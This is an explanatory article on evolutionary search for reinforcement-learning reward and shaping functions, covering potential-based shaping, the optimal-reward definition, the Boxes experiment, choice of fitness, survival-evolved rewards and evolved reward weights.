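# Evolutionary search for reward and shaping functions in reinforcement learning

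## Background: rewards, shaping and a search in two loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A person writes the reward function, the rule that turns each event into a number, and the agent gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The most direct rule for a task ("one point for reaching the goal") often gives the agent very little to learn from, but a rule that gives rewards more often may teach it something other than the task. Evolutionary search automates part of writing the reward function. A computer keeps a collection of possible reward functions, trains an agent on each, measures how well the trained agents do the real task, and makes new functions by altering and combining the ones that worked best.

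### A small grid with a distant goal

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on a task small enough to follow by hand. The agent must get from one corner of a 9×9 grid to the opposite corner. A wall with a single opening crosses the grid, and the layout changes from one attempt, or episode, to the next.

A state is the situation at one moment, here the agent's cell, the direction it faces and the layout of the walls. The relevant actions are turning left, turning right and stepping forward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode ends at the goal or after 324 steps. The reward is zero on every step except the one that reaches the goal, where it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324).

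The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and is 0.99 here. An agent that arrives on its 20th step gets a reward of 0.94, which is a return of 0.78 measured from the start. If it arrives on its 200th step, the return is 0.06. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state.

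This reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, here at most once an episode. (A dense reward arrives at most steps.) To see why a sparse reward is slow to learn from, take Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every entry starts at zero. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every r is zero, so the bracket is zero and the table doesn't change. With all entries equal, the agent chooses actions at random. Its first success changes only the entry for the final step. The entry for the step before that changes only when the agent next takes that step, so the information spreads slowly back towards the start. Wiewiora (2003), in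 *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, cites earlier work on tasks of this kind, which found that if the table starts below the true values, the time the agent takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Modern algorithms can solve a grid this small. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO, which adjusts a neural-network policy directly, and gave each run three million steps. All ten runs on the sparse reward learned the task. They also built a harder version in which lava replaces the wall and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. There the average success rate after training was 76%, and one run in ten never learned. After roughly the first 100,000 steps, most failed episodes ran out of time rather than ending in the lava, and in 88% of the timeouts they examined, the agent had never made it through the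 opening in the lava line.

### A bonus that changes the task

Animal trainers face the same problem. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. In reinforcement learning, the designer adds a shaping term F to the task's own reward r, so the agent trains on r + F. The designer still judges the result by the task objective, which in the grid means reaching the goal.

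An obvious shaping term rewards progress towards a goal, but it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the case to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row loses 1 point in either direction, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The direct ride from the far end therefore earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for every forward move along the row raises this to 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But one move forward and one back, which used to lose 2 points,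 now earns 2 − 1 = 1. Each such loop before finishing adds 1 point, so a rider who makes a hundred of them earns 206, and the best policy under the new reward is to keep looping and never reach the goal.

Discounting limits what endless circling can earn, though not necessarily by enough. In the grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a bonus equal to the fraction of the starting distance that each step gains, with no charge for steps away from the goal. The starting distance in a straight line is about 8.5 cells, so a step directly towards the goal pays 1/8.5, or 0.118. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions (step, two turns, step back, two turns) and collects the bonus once per round:

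0.118 × (1 + γ⁶ + γ¹² + …) = 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

An agent six cells from the goal, with a clear path to it, collects at most 6 × 0.118 = 0.71 in bonuses by walking there, plus less than 1 for reaching the goal. Circling earns more reward, even with the 324-step limit. In 20 runs with this bonus, ten on each version of the grid, no agent learned the task, and the trained policies moved in loops in almost every test episode. On the version with a plain wall, agents had done better without any bonus.

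### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping terms are safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and let the shaping term be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. By the theorem, adding such a term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Adding any other function of the transition changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

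The first half has a short proof. Take any path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the discounted shaping terms along it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. The sum telescopes, and what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero because γ is below 1. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in every terminal state, which makes the term zero. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent does not choose. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. The optimal Q-value under shaping is the original optimal Q-value minus Φ(s). Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also keep their rank.

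The potential must be zero at terminal states, a condition that is easy to overlook. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. A nonzero terminal potential would therefore stay in the total and could favour one ending over another.

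Shaping that follows the theorem gives the agent no incentive to loop in either example above. In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 points for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back, so a loop again loses 2 points. In the grid, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance. A six-action circle from state s earns (γ⁶ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive but at most about 0.06 if s is no farther from the goal than the start. Circling is still worse than walking to the goal, because both earn a total shaping reward of −Φ(s) but only walking to the goal earns the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

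The theorem therefore rules out the bicycle problem for one family of shaping terms. Because that family leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it also cannot repair a task reward that specifies the wrong objective. The second half of the theorem is weaker than people sometimes think. Other shaping terms have no guarantee that covers every environment, but they can be safe in particular environments or under extra assumptions.

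The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around the lava. Each row below covers ten runs. The learning score is the area under the curve of success during training, from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Learning score | Runs that never learned | Early training episodes ending in lava |
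|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.56 | 1 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 | 29% |
| Careless progress bonus | 0.00 | 10 | 8% |

The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the opening, and it helped. The straight-line potential ignores the lava. Its score is not distinguishable from that of the sparse reward, but it caused more than twice as many early deaths. The rule about terminal states sets Φ to zero in the lava, while Φ is negative everywhere else, so a fatal step halfway to the goal earns about +0.5, against +0.12 for the best step forward. The shaping rewards even out over whole episodes, but an agent with a nearly random policy has not learned that yet. On the plain-wall grid, with a narrower field of view for the agent, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 with the sparse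 reward did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for this, but the results did not support it.

### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents that have the same experiences. One receives a potential-based shaping term. The other does not, but its initial Q-values for each state s are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that the two Q-tables change by the same amount at every update.

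The proof goes by induction. Write Q₀ for the first agent's starting table, and suppose that up to now both tables have changed by the same amount Δ. The first agent's next correction is proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The second agent sees only r, but its table contains the potentials:

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

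Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values will behave identically in both agents. Such rules include greedy (take the action with the highest Q-value), ε-greedy (the same with occasional random actions) and the usual softmax.

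For agents of this kind, the result means that potential-based shaping gives no benefit that better starting Q-values could not also give. It also means that poor starting Q-values can make a good potential ineffective. Müller and Kudenko showed this on a 25×25 grid with reward only at the goal, using the optimal value function as the potential. With this shaping, every optimal action gets a reward of exactly zero and every other action gets less than zero. When all Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the agent still had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked quickly but took a long time to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. Moving the starting value 0.01 away from zero, so that it slightly underestimated the optimal actions, solved that problem.

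Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence without qualification to neural networks, which have no table to fill in. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) took the equivalence as a reason to look beyond this kind of shaping, which does not redefine the problem and can be "learned away" in time. Niekum wanted rewards that define a new problem that is easier to solve and has a closely related solution. Such rewards may be useful even when the designer knows exactly what the task is. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out that an agent with limited abilities may serve its designer better if its goals differ from the designer's, an idea that leads to a formal definition of the optimal reward. However, the shaping theorem no longer applies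 to these rewards, so another check is needed to catch unintended behavior, such as riding a bicycle in circles.

### Searching for a reward by evolution

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods that imitate natural selection. It needs only a way to score solutions, not a formula for improving them. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Gulčíková, 2025), a thesis on evolved shaping functions, describes the standard parts. The search keeps a population of candidates, usually random at first, and a fitness function scores each one. Selection then picks parents for the next generation, giving fitter candidates better odds. In tournament selection, for instance, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. Weaker candidates also need some chance of being selected, because otherwise the population soon converges on the first decent solution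 and stays there.

New candidates come from crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and mutation, which makes a small random change to one. Suppose a candidate reward for the grid consists of three numbers: a bonus for getting closer to the goal, a penalty for each step and a bonus for entering a new cell. Crossover that takes the first number from (0.5, −0.01, 0) and the other two from (0, −0.05, 0.2) gives (0.5, −0.05, 0.2), and mutation might then change the −0.05 to −0.03. When candidates are whole formulas or programs, the search is called genetic programming. Because these steps are partly random, a good candidate can easily be lost, so many algorithms use elitism, which copies the best one or few candidates into the next generation unchanged.

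For rewards the expensive part is the score. A reward function has no fitness until an agent has learned from it, so each evaluation contains a complete training run. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, draw the combination as two loops, with evolution on the outside and an agent acting in its environment on the inside. For candidate rewards, the procedure looks like this:

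```
 1  fill the population with N random candidate rewards
 2  repeat for G generations:                          # outer loop
 3      for each candidate reward R in the population:
 4          create an untrained agent
 5          repeat for T steps:                        # inner loop
 6              act, receive reward from R, update the policy
 7          fitness of R = task objective the agent reaches
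 8      copy the fittest candidates unchanged          # elitism
 9      fill the other places by selection, crossover, mutation
10  return the fittest candidate reward found
```

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner is the algorithm that runs this loop, together with its settings, and it stays the same while the rewards vary. The agent has no access to the task objective unless R includes it, and the outer loop receives only the number in line 7 from the training. R may add a shaping term to the task's own reward or replace that reward altogether.

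Line 7 also provides some of the protection that the shaping theorem does. If the careless progress bonus were a candidate in the grid, its agent would circle until time ran out, its fitness would be close to zero, and selection would probably discard it, even without a restriction to potentials. But the theorem holds for every environment and learner, whereas a fitness score covers only the learner and environments that produced it, and depends on the designer measuring the right thing.

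The two-loop search differs from evolving policies directly, where each candidate is a policy that the search itself alters, and no agent learns from a reward in between. It also differs from inferring a reward from demonstrations, which means looking for a reward that would explain examples of expert behaviour. The two-loop search needs no expert, only a way to score what an agent does.

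## What the search optimises: fitness and the optimal reward

The outer loop keeps the candidate rewards whose agents score best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defined the target of this search, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) extended the definition to agents that cannot observe everything they need to know. Singh and colleagues came to the question from psychology, where hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will work for hours on a mechanical puzzle that gives them nothing. On their account, evolution favours a reward if the animals that learn from it leave more offspring, even if the reward has no obvious connection with offspring.

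### The optimal reward

The definition fits on one line:

r* = argmax_{r ∈ 𝓡} 𝔼_{M ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, all its settings and its way of representing states. A(r) is the same agent learning from the reward r.
- M is an environment, drawn at random from a distribution P. In the grid of the previous section, P would be the distribution of wall layouts.
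- ⟨A(r), M⟩ is one lifetime of the agent in M, and h is the history of that lifetime: every observation and action, including the mistakes the agent made while it was learning.
- F is the fitness function, which turns a history into a number, such as the number of meals eaten.
- The two 𝔼 signs are averages, the inner one over lifetimes in a given environment and the outer one over environments.
- 𝓡 is the set of rewards under consideration, and argmax picks the member of 𝓡 with the highest average.

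The set 𝓡 must include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for exactly what F measures. If F is the number of meals, the fitness-based reward is one point per meal. The optimal reward r* yields the highest fitness of any reward in 𝓡, so it can never do worse than the fitness-based reward.

This guarantee holds for the reward with the highest true average fitness. A real search tries a limited number of rewards and estimates each average from a limited number of lifetimes, so it can return a reward that is worse than the fitness-based one. Designers can check for this by training agents on each reward and comparing their fitness in new environments.

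r* can do better than the fitness-based reward only if something prevents the agent from following the policy that collects the most fitness-based reward possible given what it can observe. An agent's total fitness-based reward equals its fitness, so no policy could have higher expected fitness than this one. If the agent followed it from the first step of its life, changing the reward could not help.

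One possible obstacle is time, since F includes the part of its life that an agent spends behaving badly while it learns. Singh and colleagues note that fitness over a whole lifetime usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach. Another is memory. In their second experiment, a foraging agent that cannot remember where it has already looked does far better with a lasting reward for actions it has not tried recently. The algorithm may also fall short, for example by exploring too little or by discounting later rewards when F gives a meal at step 9,000 the same weight as a meal at step 10.

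So r* depends on the learner and the environments as well as on the task. A reward that helps a slow learner may not help a fast one. Singh and colleagues cite a parallel argument about human desires by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. A person who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best by simply trying to maximise the number of their descendants, but people without that understanding benefit from wanting food and sex for their own sake.

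Potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, can help when the agent needs more time to learn. But Singh and colleagues argue that an agent that can never reach an optimal policy may need a reward that changes its behaviour permanently.

### The Boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a world small enough to search almost exhaustively. Barriers with gaps in them divide a 6×6 grid into four 3×3 rooms. Boxes stand in two of the grid's four corners, which makes six possible environments, and they stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions (a move sometimes fails), open a box or eat.

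A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent must eat while the box is half-open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step before it is hungry again.

The agent uses tabular Q-learning with occasional random actions and a discount factor of 0.99. It observes its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether its cell contains food. The reward depends only on hunger and the state of the boxes, which leaves seven possible combinations. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, each assigning every combination a value between −1 and 1. For each function they also tried several learning rates and rates of random action, and kept the best result.

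They ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so that no agent could gain any fitness in the first half of its life. These are the winning rewards, next to the best fitness-based reward in each condition:

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
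|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

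In the constant condition, the best reward function rewards the agent for a half-open box even if the agent fails to eat. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is −0.01, but a hungry agent otherwise gets −0.05, so opening a box raises the reward by 0.04.

This matters a great deal before there is any food. Under the fitness-based reward, every step of the first half gives −0.01 whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same return, −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Under the best reward, an agent that never opens a box has a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. If it opens one every ten steps, its return, counted from a step with a half-open box, is

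−5 + 0.04 × (1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + …) = −5 + 0.04/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ −4.58

The agent therefore learns where the boxes are, how to get to them and how to open them. When food arrives at step 10,000, it only has to learn when to eat. The fitness curves are consistent with this explanation. From step 10,000 onwards, agents with the best reward gained fitness at a nearly constant rate, but agents with the fitness-based reward started slowly and sped up as they learned that opening boxes leads to food.

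Once there was food, agents with the best reward also ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the average walk between the boxes is shorter than that, so using both gives more food. The higher reward for eating when both boxes are open (0.5 against 0.3 in the step condition) probably encourages agents to alternate, because the other box is most likely to be open if the agent has just been there.

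The clearest evidence that r* makes up for a weakness in the learner comes from comparing fitness-based rewards with each other. Each gives one value for being satiated and a lower one for being hungry. These rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so they all have the same optimal policies in this world, where the agent's life is not divided into episodes. Yet a slightly negative reward for hunger did far better than a reward of zero. The difference must therefore come from how the agent learns. Q-values start near zero, so a small penalty at each step lowers the value of each action the agent tries below the values of untried ones, and the agent keeps trying new actions.

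The search was exhaustive rather than evolutionary. Testing 54,000 rewards for 200 lifetimes each takes 10.8 million lifetimes for each condition and each setting of the learner. That is feasible for a table of seven values in a 36-cell grid, but with a larger set of rewards or a slower simulator, a search can test only a sample of the rewards.

### Choosing the fitness

In Boxes, some rewards kept both boxes open more often than the best reward did but produced less fitness, because their agents did not take the time to eat. The earlier paper has a similar case, in which food is in one corner, water is in another and agents cannot eat when thirsty. Only time spent not hungry counts towards fitness. All the rewards that beat the best fitness-based one gave agents less for being thirsty than for not being thirsty, and the best difference was small, at 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of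 thirst far more of the time, but the agents drank so much that they ate too little.

The outer loop rejected these rewards because F counted food. If F had counted open boxes or time without thirst, the same search would have selected these rewards. F may also omit something the designer took for granted, such as staying upright. In one later search, for example, a simulated humanoid learned to jump and then fall.

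Even when the designer measures the right thing, there are several ways to reduce a training run to one number. Singh and colleagues used the total score over the whole lifetime. The obvious alternative is the score at the end of training, which can rank rewards differently. Suppose that agents trained with a fast reward have a success rate of zero for 10,000 steps and 60% after that, while agents trained with a slow reward stay at zero for 50,000 steps and then reach 90%. The slow reward has the higher final score. Over 100,000 steps, the fast reward has the higher total, at 0.6 × 90,000 = 54,000 against 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000. Over 200,000 steps, the slow reward has the higher total, at 135,000 against 114,000. The ranking by total score therefore depends on how long a lifetime the designer chooses.

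The total score suits agents that must perform while they learn, such as a robot already at work. It can also favour a reward that quickly teaches a mediocre habit, such as waiting beside a single box, and then keeps the agent from moving past it. The final score suits agents that will be trained in simulation and used afterwards. However, performance often rises and falls during training, so a single measurement may fall on a brief peak, and a search that compares thousands of candidates will tend to choose those measured at a peak. Averaging over the last part of training makes this less likely, though the agent may still have learned a trick that works only in the test environment.

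Averaging over several environments makes such tricks less useful. In Boxes, the position of the boxes changed between lifetimes, while the rules for getting food stayed the same. A reward for standing in the north-east corner might work in an environment with a box there, but it would fail in others. The average therefore favours a reward for whatever helps in every environment (opening boxes) and leaves each agent to learn the rest. However, an average can hide a complete failure. A reward whose agents eat 600 meals in each of five environments and none in the sixth averages 500, which beats a reward whose agents eat 480 in all six. Environments with larger scores will also dominate the average unless the designer rescales the scores.

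Some designers may want a reward that works reliably more than one that works brilliantly on occasion. They can subtract a penalty for variation between training runs, for instance

fitness = mean score − 2 × standard deviation

This can favour agents that reliably do nothing. On the lava grid in the previous section, 7 of 10 runs learned the task with the straight-line potential, and none of 10 did with the careless progress bonus. If a run scores 1 for learning the task and 0 otherwise, the straight-line potential has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46, for a fitness of about −0.22. The progress bonus has a mean and standard deviation of 0, so its fitness is 0 and the search ranks it higher. A smaller penalty, or a minimum mean score for every candidate, would avoid this.

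For some tasks, nobody can write down a good F. Natural walking and considerate driving are hard to define in a formula, but people recognise them when they see them. The designer can then ask people to compare videos of trained agents, as in REvolve, a system that evolves reward code. Such a search favours behaviour that looks right to people in the clips and from the camera angle they are shown. A robot hand between the camera and an object can look as if it is holding the object. Judges may also miss rare failures, because short clips seldom contain them.

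### Rewards that evolve by survival

Some simulations have no explicit fitness function. Agents live together in one world, reproduce if they do well enough and pass their reward functions on to their children. A reward function spreads if the agents that learn from it have more surviving descendants.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built an early world of this kind, with plants to eat, predators, walls and trees to hide in. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt it because the original report left out many settings and had no statistical tests. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network chooses its moves, and learning changes it throughout life. The evaluation network rates how good the current situation is, and stays fixed from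 birth. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this rating:

r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

Agents inherit the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, with mutations. The formula is the same as a potential-based shaping term with γ = 1, but it is not added to a task reward, so the agent learns only from the inherited ratings. Singh and colleagues distinguish this from their own approach because a rating of situations is closer to a value function than to a reward.

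Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each type of agent and measured how long the population lasted before its last agent died. Populations of neural agents with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, against 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone. Populations with fixed random networks lasted 905 steps, and those that moved at random lasted 864. Adding evolution to learning therefore extended survival by about 60 steps. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much the evolved goals contributed, because evolution also shaped the behaviour that agents were born with.

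Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed this ambiguity by giving every newborn a randomly initialised policy, so that a child inherits only its parent's reward and a share of its energy. Their agents are discs that move around a flat world, eat food and spend energy on movement and on staying alive. At each step an agent may die, with a probability that rises with age and falls with energy, or have a child, with a probability that rises with energy. The reward has two inherited weights:

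reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (size of motor action)

The weights started near zero, and each child's weights differed from its parent's by a random amount, usually small but occasionally large. The population was around 130 to 150 agents, and each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs the weight for food became positive, and in most agents it exceeded 4. The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect when movement uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which otherwise have nothing to learn from until they find food. This is plausible because an agent lived for 6,310 steps on average and updated its policy once every 1,024 steps, so it had only about six updates in which to learn to forage.

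The strength of selection depended on how hard it was to get food. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents lived about 19 times as long, and the weights hardly moved from zero. The weights also did not evolve when food was always near the centre. When the cluster of food moved to another corner after every 1,000 items eaten, the food weight evolved much as before, and the weight for movement became mostly negative in all five runs.

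Selection for survival also left some harmful rewards in place. Kanagawa and Doya added a poisonous food that costs energy, which the agents could tell apart from normal food. In most runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because the reward for normal food was larger and there was up to three times as much normal food as poison. A population can keep a harmful reward for a long time if it gets enough else right, so the survival of a reward function is weak evidence that each of its parts is beneficial.

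Such a world may have no fixed best reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the definition of r* to populations and point out that the other agents are part of each agent's environment. As those agents evolve, the environment changes, and so does the best reward.

### RULE: a mother's experience changes the reward

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, a parent's experience does not affect the reward its child inherits, which changes only through random mutation. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let a parent's experience change the reward directly, using a method called Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE).

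Bailey's agents live in a simulated ecosystem, where they eat plants, mate and collect objects. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including food eaten (with a starting weight of 0.3), offspring (1.0), coins collected (0.3) and pain (fixed at −1). Each agent inherits its mother's weights, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When an agent becomes a mother, RULE compares the reward she has collected from each component with that expectation. If she has collected more, the weight and the expectation both go up by a small fixed amount; if less, both go down. Her child inherits the new values. These updates happen while the simulation runs, without a separate step to rank candidates.

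All the agents share one policy, which learns from all their experience, so a single child with an unusual weight has little effect on behaviour. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote. Mothers who happened to collect few coins pass on a lower weight for coins. If collecting few coins also leaves more time for eating and mating, there will be more such mothers, the average weight will fall, and the shared policy will gradually shift away from collecting coins.

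Bailey tested this by supplying enough coins to threaten the population's survival. Coins are useless to the agents, but the initial policy had learned to collect them. With that policy fixed, populations could survive up to 30 new coins every ten seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the agents spent too much time collecting them. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 to far beyond that limit, at one of two speeds. Some runs also included ordinary genetic evolution of traits such as body size and lifespan. The table shows how many populations survived.

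| What could change | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genetic traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and genetic traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and reward (RULE) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, reward (RULE) and genetic traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Continued learning without RULE helped populations last about 50% longer, but they eventually died out because the reward still favoured collecting coins. With RULE, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations, and the agents left many coins on the ground.

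RULE could also raise a weight. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. The weight for food fell at the same time, from 0.3 to 0.13 or less, as the agents came to live on vitamins. In a further test, the agents had never seen coins and the weight for coins started near zero. It stayed there when the coins were useless and rose to 1 when they were vitamins. When the coins were poisonous, nine of 12 populations survived a weak poison that became more common slowly, but none of 12 survived a strong poison that became more common quickly. The agents started with a habit of collecting coins, and the populations facing the strong poison died out before the weight had fallen far enough.

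An agent's reward weights and its behaviour influence each other, so the learner might in principle raise the weights to collect more reward for the same behaviour. Bailey looked for this in runs with a constant supply of coins and found no systematic rise. The results were less clear in runs that combined RULE with genetic evolution. At the slower increase, the agents evolved to about half their original maximum body weight, and their maximum lifespan fell from 200 seconds to 118. These small, short-lived agents formed very large populations, which by the end collected coins about as fast as the coins appeared. The populations survived, which was the only test, without giving up the useless activity.

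RULE also starts from a good deal of human design. Bailey chose the seven components, set their starting weights by trial and error and trained the first policy until a population could sustain itself. The method adjusts the weights of those components but cannot add a new one, so an event with no component in the reward can never acquire a weight.

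## Evolving numbers: reward weights, potentials and reward signals

In the simplest search space, a candidate reward is a list of numbers. A person writes the reward as a formula with some numbers left open, and the outer loop chooses them. Kanagawa and Doya left two weights open, and Bailey left seven. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes the familiar manual routine, in which designers start with a simple reward such as distance travelled, train an agent, watch the result, then add a term or change a weight and train again. A search over numbers automates the changes to the weights, but the designer still has to think of the terms.

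### A walking reward with three weights

Suppose a simulated robot should walk as far as possible in 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds each, and an episode ends early if it falls. The designer chooses three terms:

reward per step = w₁ × speed − w₂ × effort + w₃

Speed is in metres per second, effort measures how hard the motors work, and w₃ is a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Mutation and crossover act on the list (w₁, w₂, w₃), called the genome. Fitness is the distance the trained robot covers, averaged over several test episodes.

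To keep the arithmetic short, let the robot have only three ways to behave. It can stand still with no effort. It can dive forward at 2.5 metres per second with an effort of 2, and fall after 40 steps, having covered 2 metres. Or it can walk at 1 metre per second with an effort of 1 for the whole episode, and cover 20 metres. Without discounting, four genomes give these totals:

| Genome | Standing | Diving | Walking | Highest total | Distance |
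|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5, 1) | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | Standing | 0 m |
| (1, 1.1, 0) | 0 | 12 | −100 | Diving | 2 m |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 52 | 400 | Walking | 20 m |
| (1, 0.6, 5) | 5,000 | 252 | 5,400 | Walking | 20 m |

Suppose the random starting population includes the first two genomes. The search trains a new agent on each and measures distances of 0 and 2 metres. Selection therefore favours the second genome, even though its robot only falls forward. Mutation adds a small random number to one or more weights. If it lowers the second weight from 1.1 to 0.6, the result is the third genome, and a robot trained on that can cover 20 metres. The third genome then becomes the most likely parent, and most of the next generation are variations on it.

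The fourth genome shows why the search has to train an agent and can't just calculate each behaviour's total reward. Walking still has the highest total, but standing earns 93% as much. If a beginner can stand but falls whenever it tries to walk, each attempt loses it about 5 points for every step left in the episode. The agent may well settle for standing, and its fitness is then zero even though the reward ranks the three behaviours sensibly.

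Only the ratios between the weights decide which policy is optimal, though their overall size can still affect learning.

### Re-weighting standard rewards

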